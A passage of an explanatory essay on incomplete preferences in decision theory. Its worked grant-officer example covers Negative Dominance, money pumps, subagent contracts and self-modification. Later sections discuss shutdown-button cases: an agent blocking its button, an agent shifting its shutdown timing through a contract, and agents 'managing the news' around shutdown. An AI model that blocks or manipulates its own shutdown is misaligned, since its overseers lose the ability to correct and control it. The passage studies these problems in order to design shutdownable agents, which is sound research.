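2. By independence, she is indifferent between Z and a lottery that gives each of these four results a quarter chance.
3. Improving (0, 4) to (0, 8) and (4, 0) to (8, 0) makes the lottery better, so she now prefers it to Z.
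4. The results (0, 8) and (4, 8) differ only in health, so she can replace that pair with (2, 8). She can likewise replace (8, 4) and (8, 0) with (8, 2). She therefore prefers an even toss between (2, 8) and (8, 2) to Z.

She prefers neither (2, 8) nor (8, 2) to (4, 4), so this violates Negative Dominance. The conflict arises even if she accepts some trade-offs. An officer whose weight on health could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7 still has gaps between Z and both results.

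Lederman responds by keeping the gaps and Negative Dominance and weakening independence. He proves that such a theory is consistent, and it also respects stochastic dominance. But an officer who follows her best plan through a decision tree with chance events may then have to act against a strict preference, because the guarantee against this depended on independence.

The alternative is to reject Negative Dominance. Francis and Gustafsson compare a job that pays $160,000 with 35 days of holiday to an even gamble between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. The job offers more money and more holiday than the gamble does on average, so someone who values both linearly would presumably prefer it to the gamble, without preferring it to either of the gamble's results. Francis and Gustafsson think that Negative Dominance gives too much weight to overall rankings of outcomes and too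 little to the considerations behind them.

The principle also gives odd results when choices accumulate. Suppose the officer can either make two separate tosses between C and D or fund Z twice, and that scores add up. The tosses yield (20, 0), (10, 10) or (0, 20), while funding Z twice yields (8, 8) for certain. Since she prefers (10, 10) to (8, 8), Negative Dominance lets her prefer the two tosses, although it forbids her to prefer one toss to funding Z once. Doubling both options does not seem like a good reason for this difference.

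### The argument from other people's prospects

In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) use Negative Dominance to argue against gaps themselves. Their subject is value, meaning whether one life or outcome is better than another. They call two lives or outcomes incomparable when neither is better and the two are not equally good. Their example is a choice between the lives of an artist and a banker, but the two people can be replaced by two districts that each receive A or B, with one coin toss deciding both grants.

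| | Heads: North, South | Tails: North, South |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | A, B | B, A |
| Lottery 2 | A+, A | B, B |

Besides Negative Dominance, the argument uses four principles.

- Personal Good: suppose each person is equally likely to exist under either lottery. If one lottery gives some people stochastically dominant prospects and everyone else equally good ones, it is better overall.
- Incomparability Transmission: if two outcomes differ only in which of two incomparable lives one person has, the outcomes are incomparable too.
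- Small Improvements: if an outcome is incomparable with two others, someone's life in it could be made slightly better, or slightly worse, without ending either incomparability.
- Richness: the outcomes and lotteries in the example are among the things that can be compared.

(A, A) differs from (A, B) only in South's grant and from (B, A) only in North's, so by Incomparability Transmission it is incomparable with both. The same is true of (B, B). By Small Improvements, (A+, A) can also be incomparable with (A, B) and (B, A). Every outcome of Lottery 2 is then incomparable with every outcome of Lottery 1, so by Negative Dominance Lottery 2 is not better than Lottery 1. But Lottery 2 gives North a half chance of A+ instead of a half chance of A and leaves South's chances the same, so by Personal Good it is better. The principles therefore cannot all be true if A and B are incomparable.

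If the two districts' scores can be added, Lottery 1 always yields (8, 9), while Lottery 2 yields (13, 5) or (4, 14), which averages (8.5, 9.5). The officer would side with Personal Good because Lottery 2 has the higher average on both measures. This is the same choice as the one between Z and the toss, but the philosophical version reaches it without numbers. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, the revised version of the paper, applies the argument to both moral and prudential value.

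The result also covers theories on which some lives are incomparable with never existing, because B can stand for non-existence. Replacing each person with a group extends it to many trade-offs between total welfare and equality. Tarsney and colleagues also show that if all outcomes are comparable, so are all lotteries with finitely many outcomes and rational probabilities. This follows from Personal Good, given stochastic dominance, transitivity and the assumption that any large enough group could realise any level of overall value. The proof replaces the people in each possible outcome with different people, so that nobody could exist in more than one outcome. It then moves all the outcomes into a single state. This changes nobody's prospects, so the comparison between two lotteries becomes a comparison between two very large populations.

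### What a defender of gaps can give up

A defender could reject Personal Good. Some egalitarians already do, because they prefer a toss that makes two people equally well off or equally badly off to one that makes a randomly chosen person slightly better off at the other's expense. Bader, who noticed the puzzle independently, told Tarsney and colleagues that he would reject Personal Good. But Tarsney and colleagues point out that the egalitarian objection has nothing to do with incomparability, and that one can often adjust the example so that Personal Good favours the more equal outcome.

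Tarsney and colleagues think it more natural to replace Negative Dominance with a weaker principle. On the weaker version, one lottery is better than another only if every admissible completion ranks some outcome of the first above some outcome of the second. These outcomes may differ between completions. If a completion ranks A at least as high as B, it ranks (A+, A) above both outcomes of Lottery 1, and if it ranks B above A, it ranks (B, B) above both. The C and D toss also passes this test, since every weight puts at least one of them above Z. They conjecture, but do not prove, that this version is compatible with their other principles when the number of outcomes is finite.

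This reply helps people who think a gap is indeterminacy between complete rankings. It doesn't help defenders of the plain box, because their statewise principle implies Negative Dominance. They would have to give up Personal Good or another of the assumptions.

We also have independent reason to doubt that Personal Good and Negative Dominance are both true. Tarsney and colleagues give an example in which they conflict even though total welfare completely orders the outcomes. Groups of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on people come into existence in turn, with a one-third chance of stopping after each group. When the process stops, everyone in the last group has a life worth −1 and everyone in earlier groups has a life worth 1. Each person who exists has a two-thirds chance of a good life, yet the total is always −1, because the last group outnumbers all the earlier ones by one. Reversing the signs gives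 each person only a one-third chance of a good life but guarantees a total of 1. Personal Good implies that the first arrangement is better, while Negative Dominance implies that it isn't. An advocate of the argument has to explain why whichever principle fails here is still reliable in finite cases.

Tarsney and colleagues also concede that it seems backwards for principles about lotteries to determine whether an artist's life is better than a banker's. One could equally start with the comparison of lives and require the principles to fit it.

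### When a later offer is uncertain

Lotteries also arise in sequences of trades when the agent doesn't know what will come next. Suppose the officer has A and can trade it for B. If she does, there is a 50% chance that someone will later offer her A+ in exchange for B, and she intends to accept. If that offer were certain, keeping A would be a dominated plan. With a 50% chance, trading has expected scores of (4.5, 5) and keeping A has scores of (6, 2), so she has a gap between the two. The Caprice rule forbids only dominated plans, so it lets her keep A.

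Some critics say that keeping A is dominated anyway. If the offer comes, she will have missed A+, which she prefers to A. If it doesn't, she will have A where she could have had B, and she does not prefer A to B. On this view, trading can turn out better by her own preferences and can't turn out worse.

Thornley distinguishes two relations that this reasoning treats as one. One lottery statewise dominates another if its outcome is at least as good in every state and better in some. It statewise pseudodominates the other if its outcome in every state is either at least as good as the other's or separated from it by a gap, and is better in some state. Trading pseudodominates keeping A but doesn't dominate it, because there is a gap between B and A when no offer comes.

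A principle that required agents to prefer pseudodominant lotteries would be the strict principle that Francis and Gustafsson reject, and it also produces cycles between lotteries and sure things. Suppose M yields B- on heads and A+ on tails, while N yields A- on heads and B+ on tails. The officer would have to prefer B to M, because B beats B- and has a gap with A+. By the same reasoning, she would have to prefer M to A, A to N, and N to B. An agent with such a cycle is open to a forcing money pump, so the principle would expose her to worse losses than the one it was supposed to prevent.

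The principle also gives small chances too much influence. Even if the chance of the later offer were one in a thousand, the principle would require her to give up A for something that will almost certainly be B. Under her own preferences, the chance matters in a more sensible way. If the chance is q, trading has expected scores of (2 + 5q, 7 − 4q), compared with (6, 2) for A. When q is 0.8, trading is level with A on health and better on education, and when q is higher, it is better on both. When q is below 0.8, she may either trade or keep A.

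The critics' case is stronger when uncertain offers come in pairs. Suppose the officer also has B for another district and could trade it for A, with a half chance of later swapping that A for B+. This trade also has expected scores of (4.5, 5), against (2, 7) for keeping B, so she may decline it. But if she declines both trades, her total is (8, 9), while accepting both has an expected total of (9, 10). If she plans for both offers together, she will rule out declining both, as she would with Elga's two bets. An officer who considers each offer as if it were the only one can end up with a lower expected total on both scores without ever choosing a dispreferred lottery.

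### Does an agent have to fill its gaps?

These arguments are mostly about what it is rational to prefer, or which outcomes are better, and they don't predict that an agent will change her preferences. An officer who violates Negative Dominance loses nothing. If she learned of the impossibility result, she could give up that principle and leave her grants unranked. The result of Tarsney and colleagues is even less predictive, because an agent can lack a preference between two outcomes even if one of them is better.

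Choosing the plain box does have a disadvantage that an agent could notice. If the officer faces a hundred such pairs of boxes, with a fresh toss each time, always taking the plain one gives totals of about (400, 450), and always taking the sweetened one gives about (500, 550). There is about a 98 per cent chance that she will prefer the second set of totals to the first. An agent that tracks its results would therefore tend to stop taking the plain box, and a process that selects agents by their results would tend to favour those that don't take it.

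That pressure doesn't apply to the gap between A and B. The sweetened box is better on every weighting of health and education, so learning to choose it doesn't teach an officer how to rank the clinic against the school programme.

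## Would an agent with gaps commit itself in advance to fill them?

An agent that can change its own preferences might fill its gaps if it expected to do better that way. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that self-improving systems would repair preferences that wasted their resources until they behaved like expected-utility maximisers, and would then protect their goals. An agent with cyclic preferences has an obvious motive for repair, because it can lose resources by trading round the cycle and end up with less of everything it wants, but it is less clear what an agent with gaps would be repairing.

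In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth saw no need to fill the gaps. He described an agent that keeps whichever of two pizza toppings it already has, and compared it to a committee that acts only when every member agrees. He also thought many systems need incomplete preferences because what they prefer depends on their history. His example is a traveller who prefers New York to Boston if she has come from Washington, but Boston to New York if she has come from Philadelphia. A financial market is similar. The same prices can occur with different distributions of wealth among the traders, and the market has no preference between these distributions because traders never redistribute their wealth spontaneously.

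By 2023 Wentworth had changed his mind. His colleague Nate Soares had pointed out that the members of such a committee could sign a contract with one another. Wentworth and David Lorell developed this idea in *Why Not Subagents?*, where they argue that a system with incomplete preferences can commit itself to more complete ones and do better even by its original preferences.

### The contract

Suppose the officer's committee, which has a health member and an education member, knows it will be offered one trade. There is a 40% chance that it will hold A (6, 2) and be offered B (2, 7), and a 60% chance that it will hold B and be offered A+ (7, 3). The health member would veto the trade for B and the education member would veto the trade for A+, so the committee keeps what it has in either case.

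The members could do better by agreeing in advance to lift some of their vetoes. The health member allows every trade of A for B, and in return the education member allows two thirds of the trades of B for A+.

| | A | B | A+ | Expected scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 40% | 60% | 0% | (3.6, 5.0) |
| Both members lift every veto | 0% | 40% | 60% | (5.0, 4.6) |
| Contract | 0% | 60% | 40% | (4.0, 5.4) |

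The education member would not agree to lift every veto, because her expected score would fall from 5.0 to 4.6. The contract avoids that loss by leaving the chance of B at 60%. Its only effect is to replace a 40% chance of A with a 40% chance of A+, and both members prefer A+ to A.

Signing the contract amounts to choosing a complete ranking at random. With probability two thirds, the committee adopts the ranking A+ ≻ B ≻ A and accepts either trade. With probability one third, it adopts B ≻ A+ ≻ A and accepts only the trade of A for B. Both rankings complete the officer's preferences.

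Wentworth and Lorell generalise the example. They call preferences strongly incomplete if the agent prefers A+ to A but has no preference between B and either of them, the pattern that the sweetening test detects. Let p be the probability that the agent adds a preference for B over A, and q the probability that it adds a preference for A+ over B. The frequency of B rises continuously with p and falls continuously with q. If B is rarer than it was originally when p and q are both 1, q can be lowered while p stays at 1. At q = 0, B is at least as common as it was originally, so by the intermediate value theorem some value of q from 0 to 1 restores its original frequency. If B is instead more common when both are 1, lowering p while q stays at 1 restores its frequency by the same argument. Either way, the agent gets B as often as before and has exchanged some chance of A for a chance of A+.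 In the example, the frequency of B when p is 1 is 0.4 + 0.6(1 − q), which equals 0.6 when q is 2/3.

The agent gains only if both trades have some chance of occurring. If nobody ever offers A+ in exchange for B, then q makes no difference, and the only way to keep B at its original frequency is to leave p at 0. Wentworth accepts that the agent is then indifferent between its original preferences and the completed ones. Irreversible choices can rule out one of the trades, for example if nobody will trade a clinic for a school programme that has already finished.

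### Why only complete preferences would be stable

The rest of the argument shows that an agent whose preferences are not strongly incomplete already behaves like a utility maximiser. Sort its options into groups so that it has no preference between options in the same group and, for any two groups, prefers at least one option in one group to an option in the other. Suppose it prefers X in one group to Y in another, and let X′ be another member of X's group. If it had no preference between X′ and Y, its preferences would be strongly incomplete, because it would prefer X to Y but have no preference between X′ and either of them. If it preferred Y to X′, transitivity would make it prefer X to X′, which is impossible because they are in the same group. So it prefers X′ to Y. Repeating this reasoning shows that it prefers every member of X's group to every member of Y's. Numbering the groups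 from worst to best gives a utility function.

Wentworth and Lorell conclude that preferences are stable only if they are not strongly incomplete, because an agent with strongly incomplete preferences can always find a commitment that improves its prospects, while other agents have no such reason to change. Their argument doesn't determine which completion the agent will adopt. They treat that choice as a bargaining problem and say the agent could end up with a dominated completion only if bargaining broke down.

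Bargaining between separate people often breaks down. Contracts cost money to draw up, and Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that bargainers with private information cannot always reach every deal that would benefit them both. Wentworth and Lorell argue that if a market's implied preferences were incomplete, so that it did not behave like a single utility maximiser, a third party could arrange the missing contracts and earn a share of the gains.

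A single agent has no such trouble with bargaining, but its members may be only a way of describing its preferences. Petersen, who devised Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM), therefore objects that an example has to show that the agent itself, not its imagined members, strictly prefers the commitment to what it would otherwise have done. The officer prefers the contract to refusing both trades, so the question is whether she would otherwise have refused them.

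### What the authors concede

Wentworth and Lorell say that their argument is not fully rigorous and list several problems with it. One, which they call "inconsistent myopia", is that the committee judges each trade only by what it would hold immediately afterwards, yet signs the contract for the sake of the future. They suggest this makes more sense if something else shapes the agent's preferences beforehand, such as a designer, evolution or the gradient-based training of neural networks.

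They also consider letting the members look ahead when they trade. The committee might accept the worse clinic A- because it knows a colleague who will give it B in exchange. But the value of holding A- would depend on how much time is left and on what the committee learns about its colleagues, so the contract would have to commit the members to a policy for responding to new information rather than to a fixed ranking. This weakens the conclusion, because the agent has no reason to protect a ranking that changes with every piece of news about future trades. The only preferences that stay fixed are the original ones, such as the preference for A+ over A, and those were incomplete.

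The members may also disagree about which offers are likely. Suppose the health member thinks there is a 60% chance that the committee will hold A and be offered B, and the education member thinks the chance is 40%. The health member then expects to gain from a contract only if q is more than 1.2 times p, and the education member only if q is less than about 0.83 times p, so no contract of this kind will satisfy them both. Wentworth and Lorell note that people with different beliefs can also make bets or sell each other insurance, which might rescue the argument.

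### Who has a reason to commit?

Thornley mainly objects that Wentworth and Lorell consider only one rule for choosing across a gap, the one that lets each member veto trades. An officer who follows the Caprice rule and knows the chances of each offer would not refuse both trades. Refusing both would give her a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of B, and she strictly prefers the plan that replaces A with A+. So she gains nothing from the commitment that she could not get by planning ahead.

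She could get most of the gain while choosing at random across both gaps. If she accepts nine tenths of the offers of B and six tenths of the offers of A+, she ends up with A 4% of the time, B 60% and A+ 36%. This is slightly worse than the contract, which gives her A+ 40% of the time. The improvement therefore comes mostly from how often she accepts each trade, and she can achieve it without ranking B against the clinics.

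If the officer is myopic, she keeps A without knowing that she could have had A+. Thornley compares this to failing to buy a lottery ticket that would have won. Because she isn't aware of the loss, it gives her no reason to change her preferences. A far-sighted agent can avoid the loss without filling its gaps, so Thornley argues that the loss gives neither kind of agent a reason to fill them.

The dilemma is a good reply to the claim that agents will complete their preferences because they foresee losses, but some agents are far-sighted at one time and myopic at another. An officer might have a quiet week to plan and then spend a year deciding on offers in a hurry. She would have good reason to leave herself instructions, and "rank by total score" is easier to follow than a plan for every possible series of offers. An agent may also notice its losses afterwards, when it reviews a year's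 trades and finds that it could have had A+ forty times. It could respond by planning better or by adopting a ranking.

The second half of the dilemma applies to more than gaps. A myopic agent with cyclic preferences would not notice its losses either, because each trade gives it something it prefers to what it had. If such an agent ever changes, the pressure must come from whatever selects or designs it.

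### A far-sighted designer and a myopic agent

Thornley accepts that a far-sighted designer could improve a myopic agent's results by completing its preferences. He denies that this supports the traditional argument, which was about what advanced agents would do for themselves. A designer who wants an agent to have gaps can also leave them in place, although training might make this difficult.

He adds that completing the preferences doesn't always help the designer. Suppose an agent must choose between A and B without knowing which of two equally likely situations it is in. In one, choosing B leads to an offer of A+, and in the other, choosing A leads to an offer of B+, which scores (3, 8). If the agent chooses A with probability a, it passes up A+ with probability 0.5a and passes up B+ with probability 0.5(1 − a). The total is 0.5 whatever a is, so committing the agent to A or to B does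 not lower its chance of a dominated result.

If the first situation has a probability of 0.6, committing the agent to B lowers the chance of a dominated result to 0.4. The designer can lower that chance further only by making the agent far-sighted, and a far-sighted agent can avoid dominated results without completing its preferences.

This example addresses a narrower claim than the one Wentworth and Lorell make, because it covers only the agent's first choice. Suppose the agent chooses evenly between A and B at the start, then keeps whatever it has when someone offers it A+ or B+. It ends up with A and B half the time each, for expected scores of (4, 4.5). The designer could instead commit it to accept A+ and B+ whenever someone offers them. It would then get A, A+, B and B+ a quarter of the time each, which would raise its expected scores to (4.5, 5) but leave the chance of a dominated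 result at a half. The completion with a weight of 5/9 on health produces this behaviour, because it ties A with B and ranks A+ and B+ above both.

So a designer can gain by completing the preferences of an agent that must remain myopic. It is less clear why the agent would have to stay myopic, since giving it foresight would usually be a better way to prevent such losses. Thornley also points out that commitments can help a myopic agent whose preferences are already complete. If a colleague always gives A+ in return for A-, a designer might commit the agent to trade A for A-, even though it prefers A to A-. He takes this to mean that the argument is more about the value of commitments than about incomplete preferences.

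### Offers that nobody can foresee

Wentworth replies that foresight is not enough, because the Caprice rule requires the agent to know in advance which trades will be available. An agent can care about the future and model it well without knowing what offers will come. He thinks small decision trees are a poor model of realistic environments and that the Caprice rule exploits this. He also says that in all of Thornley's counterexamples the agent is merely indifferent between its original preferences and the completion. He suspects that these examples rely on an unstated assumption that many trades have no chance of happening, and that this would matter less in a world with more opportunities to trade.

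Thornley answers that an agent can treat an uncertain offer as a lottery, as the officer did with the half chance of a later offer of A+, and that this method works for trees of any size. An agent with an inaccurate model may still make mistakes, but Thornley thinks the dilemma then applies again, because either the agent is aware of a better lottery and takes it, or it isn't aware of one and has no reason to change.

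*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* agrees with Thornley and argues that agents with gaps need not play strictly dominated strategies. Petersen's theorems hold for finite decision trees of any size, and the choice rule Global-DSM also covers offers the agent did not expect.

This answers the objection that the rules work only in toy examples, but an agent with gaps must still do extra planning. Wentworth's reply is therefore strongest as a point about the effort of planning. It gives an agent with limited time a reason to adopt a ranking, even though an agent with unlimited time would not need one.

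### Paying to complete one's own preferences

If completing its preferences benefits an agent, the agent should be willing to pay for it. A reader of *Why Not Subagents?* used this idea to construct a money pump that adds an earlier choice to the sweetening pump. Before the first trade, the officer can pay a small fee to change how she will choose.

Suppose the officer tosses a fair coin at each gap. She ends up with A half the time, and with B and A+ a quarter of the time each, so her expected scores are (5.25, 3.5). In the first version of the pump, she committed only to always trade A for B. This would give her B half the time and A+ half the time, for expected scores of (4.5, 5). She has a gap between these two prospects, so she would have no reason to pay for the commitment. The reader noticed the mistake and revised the pump using Wentworth and Lorell's randomisation. The officer now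 commits to trade A for B and then to accept A+ three times out of four. She ends up with B a quarter of the time and A+ the rest, which raises her expected scores to (5.75, 4). She would pay any fee below half a point on each measure to make this commitment.

The reader later withdrew the argument as a criticism of the Caprice rule, because the pump works only if the officer sometimes keeps A at the first node, which the Caprice rule never allows. The reader concluded, with about 80% confidence, that the rule makes self-modification pointless. The pump still works against an officer who tosses a coin at every gap in her preferences but is far-sighted enough to understand the offer to change her.

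### Would an agent protect its gaps?

An agent that doesn't need to fill the gaps in its preferences might still not want to keep them. Omohundro claims that agents protect their goals, because an agent is more likely to achieve a goal if its future versions pursue it too. This might seem to give an agent a reason to keep its gaps, since filling one changes its preferences.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, formalised this argument and looked for cases where it fails. They concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of doing so and evaluates the future with its current utility function. Such an agent would not swap a difficult goal for an easy one, because its current goal would then go unmet.

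An agent's reason to keep its strict preferences does not extend to its preferential gaps. Suppose the officer considers changing herself so that she always prefers B to A. She foresees that she would then choose B whenever she could have either. By her current preferences she has no objection, since she does not prefer A to B. Thornley concedes in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) that agents have an instrumental reason to maintain their strict preferences but apparently none to maintain their gaps. He adds that the risk of agents filling their gaps is greater because doing so is one way, though not the only way, to avoid dominated plans.

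By the same reasoning, the officer has no objection to keeping her gaps either, so small advantages and disadvantages could decide the matter. Filling the gaps makes planning easier, but changing oneself takes time and resources. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) describes an artificial agent for which even the few nanoseconds needed to modify its preferences might be too long, because they would delay its capture of resources. The paper also notes that an agent whose later self will want something different doesn't have to change its utility function if it can easily bind that later self. However, binding a later self by limiting what it can do fails if the agent can't specify in advance what to do in every likely situation. Simple policies, such as never accepting less than one has turned down, avoid this problem because they don't require a list of situations.

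Filling a gap may also be hard to undo. Once the officer strictly prefers B to A, she has a reason to protect that preference, because if the gap returned she might sometimes choose A. So an agent that is neutral about its gaps could lose them one by one through small conveniences or accidents and never have a reason to restore them. Accidents may matter a good deal, since *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) finds that an imperfectly optimising agent's alignment can deteriorate exponentially as it modifies itself, while limited knowledge alone does not have this effect. That analysis concerns agents with utility functions, which, unlike the neutral agent, have a reason to protect their goals.

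### Williamson's argument for keeping gaps

The philosopher Timothy L. Williamson argues that agents with gaps would often prefer to keep them. As Thornley reports the argument, an agent that turns a gap into a preference will also choose differently between other options, and some of these choices will look bad from its current perspective. Thornley said that a quick version had not convinced him and that he had not yet read the longer one.

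Whether the argument applies to the officer depends on how she fills her gaps. Suppose she decides to favour A over B in one district, and a project scoring (3, 8) over one scoring (8, 4) in another. Neither choice goes against her current preferences, but together they give her (9, 10), when the opposite choices would have given her (10, 11). This happens because the two new preferences imply different weights on health, one above 5/9 and the other below 4/9. If she adopted a single weight for everything, she would never choose a plan when she currently prefers another available one. The argument therefore gives her a reason to fill her gaps consistently, but no reason to keep them.

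The argument is stronger for agents whose preferences over lotteries don't come from a set of weights. Thornley wants artificial agents to have gaps between outcomes with different shutdown times, and also to satisfy a principle he calls Timestep Dominance: the agent prefers one lottery to another if the first has at least as high an expected score given shutdown at each possible time, and a higher one for some time. Suppose the agent can leave its shutdown button alone or block it at a small loss.

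| | Early shutdown | Late shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button | 90% chance, score 1 | 10% chance, score 3 |
| Block the button | 10% chance, score 0.9 | 90% chance, score 2.9 |

The agent prefers to leave the button alone because doing so gives a higher score no matter when shutdown comes. If it filled its gaps by ranking all outcomes by their scores, it would value leaving the button at 1.2 and blocking it at 2.7, so it would block the button. It can foresee this, and its current preferences are against it. No other completion that maximises expected utility would avoid the problem. To refuse every shift towards later shutdown that lowers its score, the agent would have to value late outcomes no more than early ones. To refuse every such shift towards earlier shutdown, it would have to value them no less. Both can't hold for all scores. The agent therefore has a reason to keep its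 gaps, as Williamson claims.

Thornley's own suggestion is similar, but it relies on the fact that filling the gaps would use up some resources. He argues that filling them would not raise the agent's expected score for any given time of shutdown, so Timestep Dominance would make the agent prefer not to do it. He describes this as a possible response that needs more work.

Wentworth's trade between gaps poses a problem for this suggestion. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* (2023) applies the contract to an agent with a shutdown button. Suppose that, without interference, the agent has a 40% chance of late shutdown with a score of 1 and a 60% chance of early shutdown with a score of 2. It commits to bringing shutdown forward in all of the late cases, for a score of 2, and postponing it in two thirds of the early ones, for a score of 3. Early shutdown still has a 60% chance and a score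 of 2, but the score for late shutdown rises from 1 to 3. If interfering doesn't lower the score, Timestep Dominance makes the agent prefer this plan. If each interference lowers the score by 0.1, the average score for early shutdown falls to about 1.93, and the principle neither requires the plan nor rules it out.

This matters to people who want to decide for themselves when to press the button. Wentworth points out that the agent's behaviour is no better for them just because it prevents as many shutdowns as it causes. *The Shutdown Problem* discusses a closely related tendency, managing the news, in which an agent arranges to be shut down after bad news and to keep running after good news. Thornley expects that an agent will usually have to give something up to do this, so Timestep Dominance will not require it, and he hopes to find a further principle that would prevent it.

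## Does an agent that avoids losses end up acting as if its preferences were complete?

The grant officer can avoid dominated plans without completing her preferences, and she has little reason to complete them in advance. But any rule that prevents losses also limits her choices. If the limits are strict enough, she will choose as someone with a complete ranking would, and it may matter little in practice that she never adopted one. How strict they are depends mainly on whether she plans her choices as a group and whether their results add together.

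### Every undominated plan fits some weight

Suppose the officer is choosing between several plans. Each has an expected score for health and one for education, so each can be plotted as a point on a plane. If she can also draw lots between plans, she can reach every point on the line between any two of them, and the points she can reach form a region with no dents.

Take an undominated plan x and shade every point that beats x on both measures. She can't reach any shaded point. The shaded area and the region she can reach have no dents and don't overlap, so a straight line can separate them. This line must pass through x, and it can't slope upwards, because it would then cut through the shaded area. All points on it therefore have the same weighted score wh + (1 − w)e, for some weight w from 0 to 1. Every plan she can reach lies on the line or on the side away from the shaded area, so none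 has a higher weighted score than x.

If she can draw lots between only finitely many plans, some suitable w lies strictly between 0 and 1, so it gives one of her completions. Conversely, any plan that is best under such a weight is undominated, because a plan that scored higher on one measure and no lower on the other would have a higher weighted score. The same argument works for any finite number of utility functions.

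The argument requires drawing lots, because without it an option such as project Z can be undominated even though it is not best under any weight.

The statistician Abraham Wald used the same geometry in the 1940s. He scored each strategy in each possible state of the world, so the states correspond to the officer's measures. His complete class theorem implies, under suitable conditions, that a strategy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to the states. These probabilities take the place of the officer's weights. In Elga's example, each of the three acceptable ways of responding to the two bets is best for some range of probabilities of an epidemic.

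### Is Wald's theorem a coherence theorem?

Thornley has argued that there are no coherence theorems, meaning theorems showing that an agent must either act like an expected-utility maximiser or follow a dominated strategy. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that Wald's theorem is one. Thornley answered that the theorem assumes the agent's preferences are already complete and transitive.

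Yudkowsky tried to establish both conditions with money pumps. He would charge an agent with cyclic preferences a penny for each trade round the cycle. If an agent had no preference between two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped him finish a pump, and the agent would have no reason to object. Thornley replied that the penny trades rule out cycles but don't establish transitivity. He added that an agent with incomplete preferences can refuse anything worse than an option it has turned down.

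Yudkowsky said he cared about whether the agent is dominated, not whether some theorem could represent it. He asked for an example of a powerful agent that isn't dominated but doesn't look like an expected-utility maximiser. Otherwise, he said, Thornley might as well point to a rock, which nobody can exploit because it has no preferences. Thornley replied that a rock is a poor example because it can be described as indifferent between everything, which would make its preferences complete. His own example was an agent, as powerful as one likes, that prefers A to A- and has a preferential gap between B and each of them. Wald's proof fails for this agent because, without completeness, the value of each result can't be given by a single number. A strategy is then not a point in space, and no line or surface can yield the probabilities.

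Thornley is right about the theorem as it stands, but an agent with gaps in its preferences can often supply the numbers another way. The officer has two utility functions, and the argument above used both scores as coordinates without ranking A against B. So if she can draw lots, any undominated plan she follows is one that some expected-utility maximiser could follow. For a single decision problem, this gives Yudkowsky much of what he wanted. It doesn't show that her preferences are complete, because the weighting of the two utility functions that fits her plan in one problem need not fit her plan in the next.

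A participant in the same discussion suggested a description that allows for this, in which the agent rolls a die to pick a utility function before each game and follows it until the game ends. Thornley thought this roughly matched a known theorem. Another participant objected that an agent with a gap is barely different from one that maximises expected utility. Thornley agreed about an agent with one gap but pointed out that an agent can have many, and may then behave quite differently.

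### Two grants in one plan

Suppose the officer must fund one project in each of two districts. The North can have A (6, 2) or B (2, 7), and the South can have B or A+ (7, 3). She knows about both choices from the start and cares only about the total scores.

| North | South | Total | Best when the weight on health is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A+ | (13, 5) | at least 5/9 |
| B | A+ | (9, 10) | from 4/9 to 5/9 |
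| B | B | (4, 14) | at most 4/9 |
| A | B | (8, 9) | never |

Considering each district separately, she can fund A in the North and B in the South without going against her preferences. But no single weight fits both choices, since choosing A over B requires a weight of at least 5/9 and choosing B over A+ requires one of at most 4/9. As a result, she scores one point lower on each measure than if she had funded B in the North and A+ in the South. The Caprice rule and Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM), Petersen's rule for picking among acceptable plans, both forbid this combination and allow the other three.

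Avoiding dominated plans also limits how she can randomize. If she tosses a coin between the plans that total (13, 5) and (4, 14), her expected total is (8.5, 9.5), which is worse on both measures than a sure (9, 10). She can randomize between two acceptable plans without such a loss only if both are best under the same weighting of the two measures.

With more choices, the acceptable plans become a much smaller share of the possible ones. Suppose the officer makes 99 choices in a year, each between a project with more health and one with more education. The two projects tie at a weight on health of 0.01 in one choice, 0.02 in the next, and so on up to 0.99. There are more than 10²⁹ ways of making these choices, but only 100 of them fit a single weight. For each of the others, some plan or mix of plans gives a better total. An officer who avoids all such losses will therefore act all year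 as if she had fixed her weight on health to within about one percentage point, even though her preferences don't specify that weight.

### When the scores do not add up

The conclusion changes if the officer won't let a gain in one district make up for a loss in the other. She then prefers one pair of grants to another only if it is at least as good for both districts and better for at least one. Funding A in the North and B in the South is no longer dominated by funding B in the North and A+ in the South, because the North would get B instead of A, and she has a preferential gap between A and B.

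She may now choose A over B in one district and B over A+ in the other, although no single w allows both choices. An observer who sees both can conclude that she isn't applying one fixed weight to health.

Even if she doesn't add scores, her choices may not reveal the gap. Suppose she cares only about which projects go ahead, not where. Funding A and B is then worse than funding A+ and B, because the only difference is that the first plan has A instead of A+. Her choices can reveal the gap only if something besides the list of funded projects matters to her, or if she makes the two choices without considering them together.

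A complete ranking of pairs of grants still fits what she did, such as one that gives health a weight of 0.7 in the North and 0.3 in the South. But a ranking with a separate weight for each district can fit any combination of choices across gaps, so we can't use it to predict what she will do in a third district.

### How past choices narrow later ones

Trammelling occurs when an agent's past choices narrow its later ones until it behaves as if its preferences were complete. In the souring pump, for example, an officer who has traded A for B must refuse A-, although she has a gap between B and A-. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* examines whether DSM would gradually remove all of an agent's freedom to choose in this way. The answer depends on what the agent knows about its later choices.

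| What the agent knows | Does trammelling occur? |
|---|---|
| The whole tree, or the chances of each possible tree | No, by an informal argument about plans |
| Not the later choices, which offer no new outcomes | No, by a proof that excludes chance events |
| Not the later choices, which do offer new outcomes | Sometimes, up to a limit, again without chance events |
| Neither the later choices nor how chance will affect them | Petersen leaves this case for later work |

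For an agent that knows the tree, Petersen and Eric Chen rely on Richard Bradley's distinction between permitted, required and actual choices. Suppose a hungry and thirsty mule can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule starts walking, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it still picked its destination arbitrarily. Likewise, the officer who refuses A- is only carrying out a plan that she was free to choose or not. If more choices follow the end of the tree, they are part of a larger tree. A plan says what to do in every contingency, so no narrowing occurs beyond what her chosen plan already contained.

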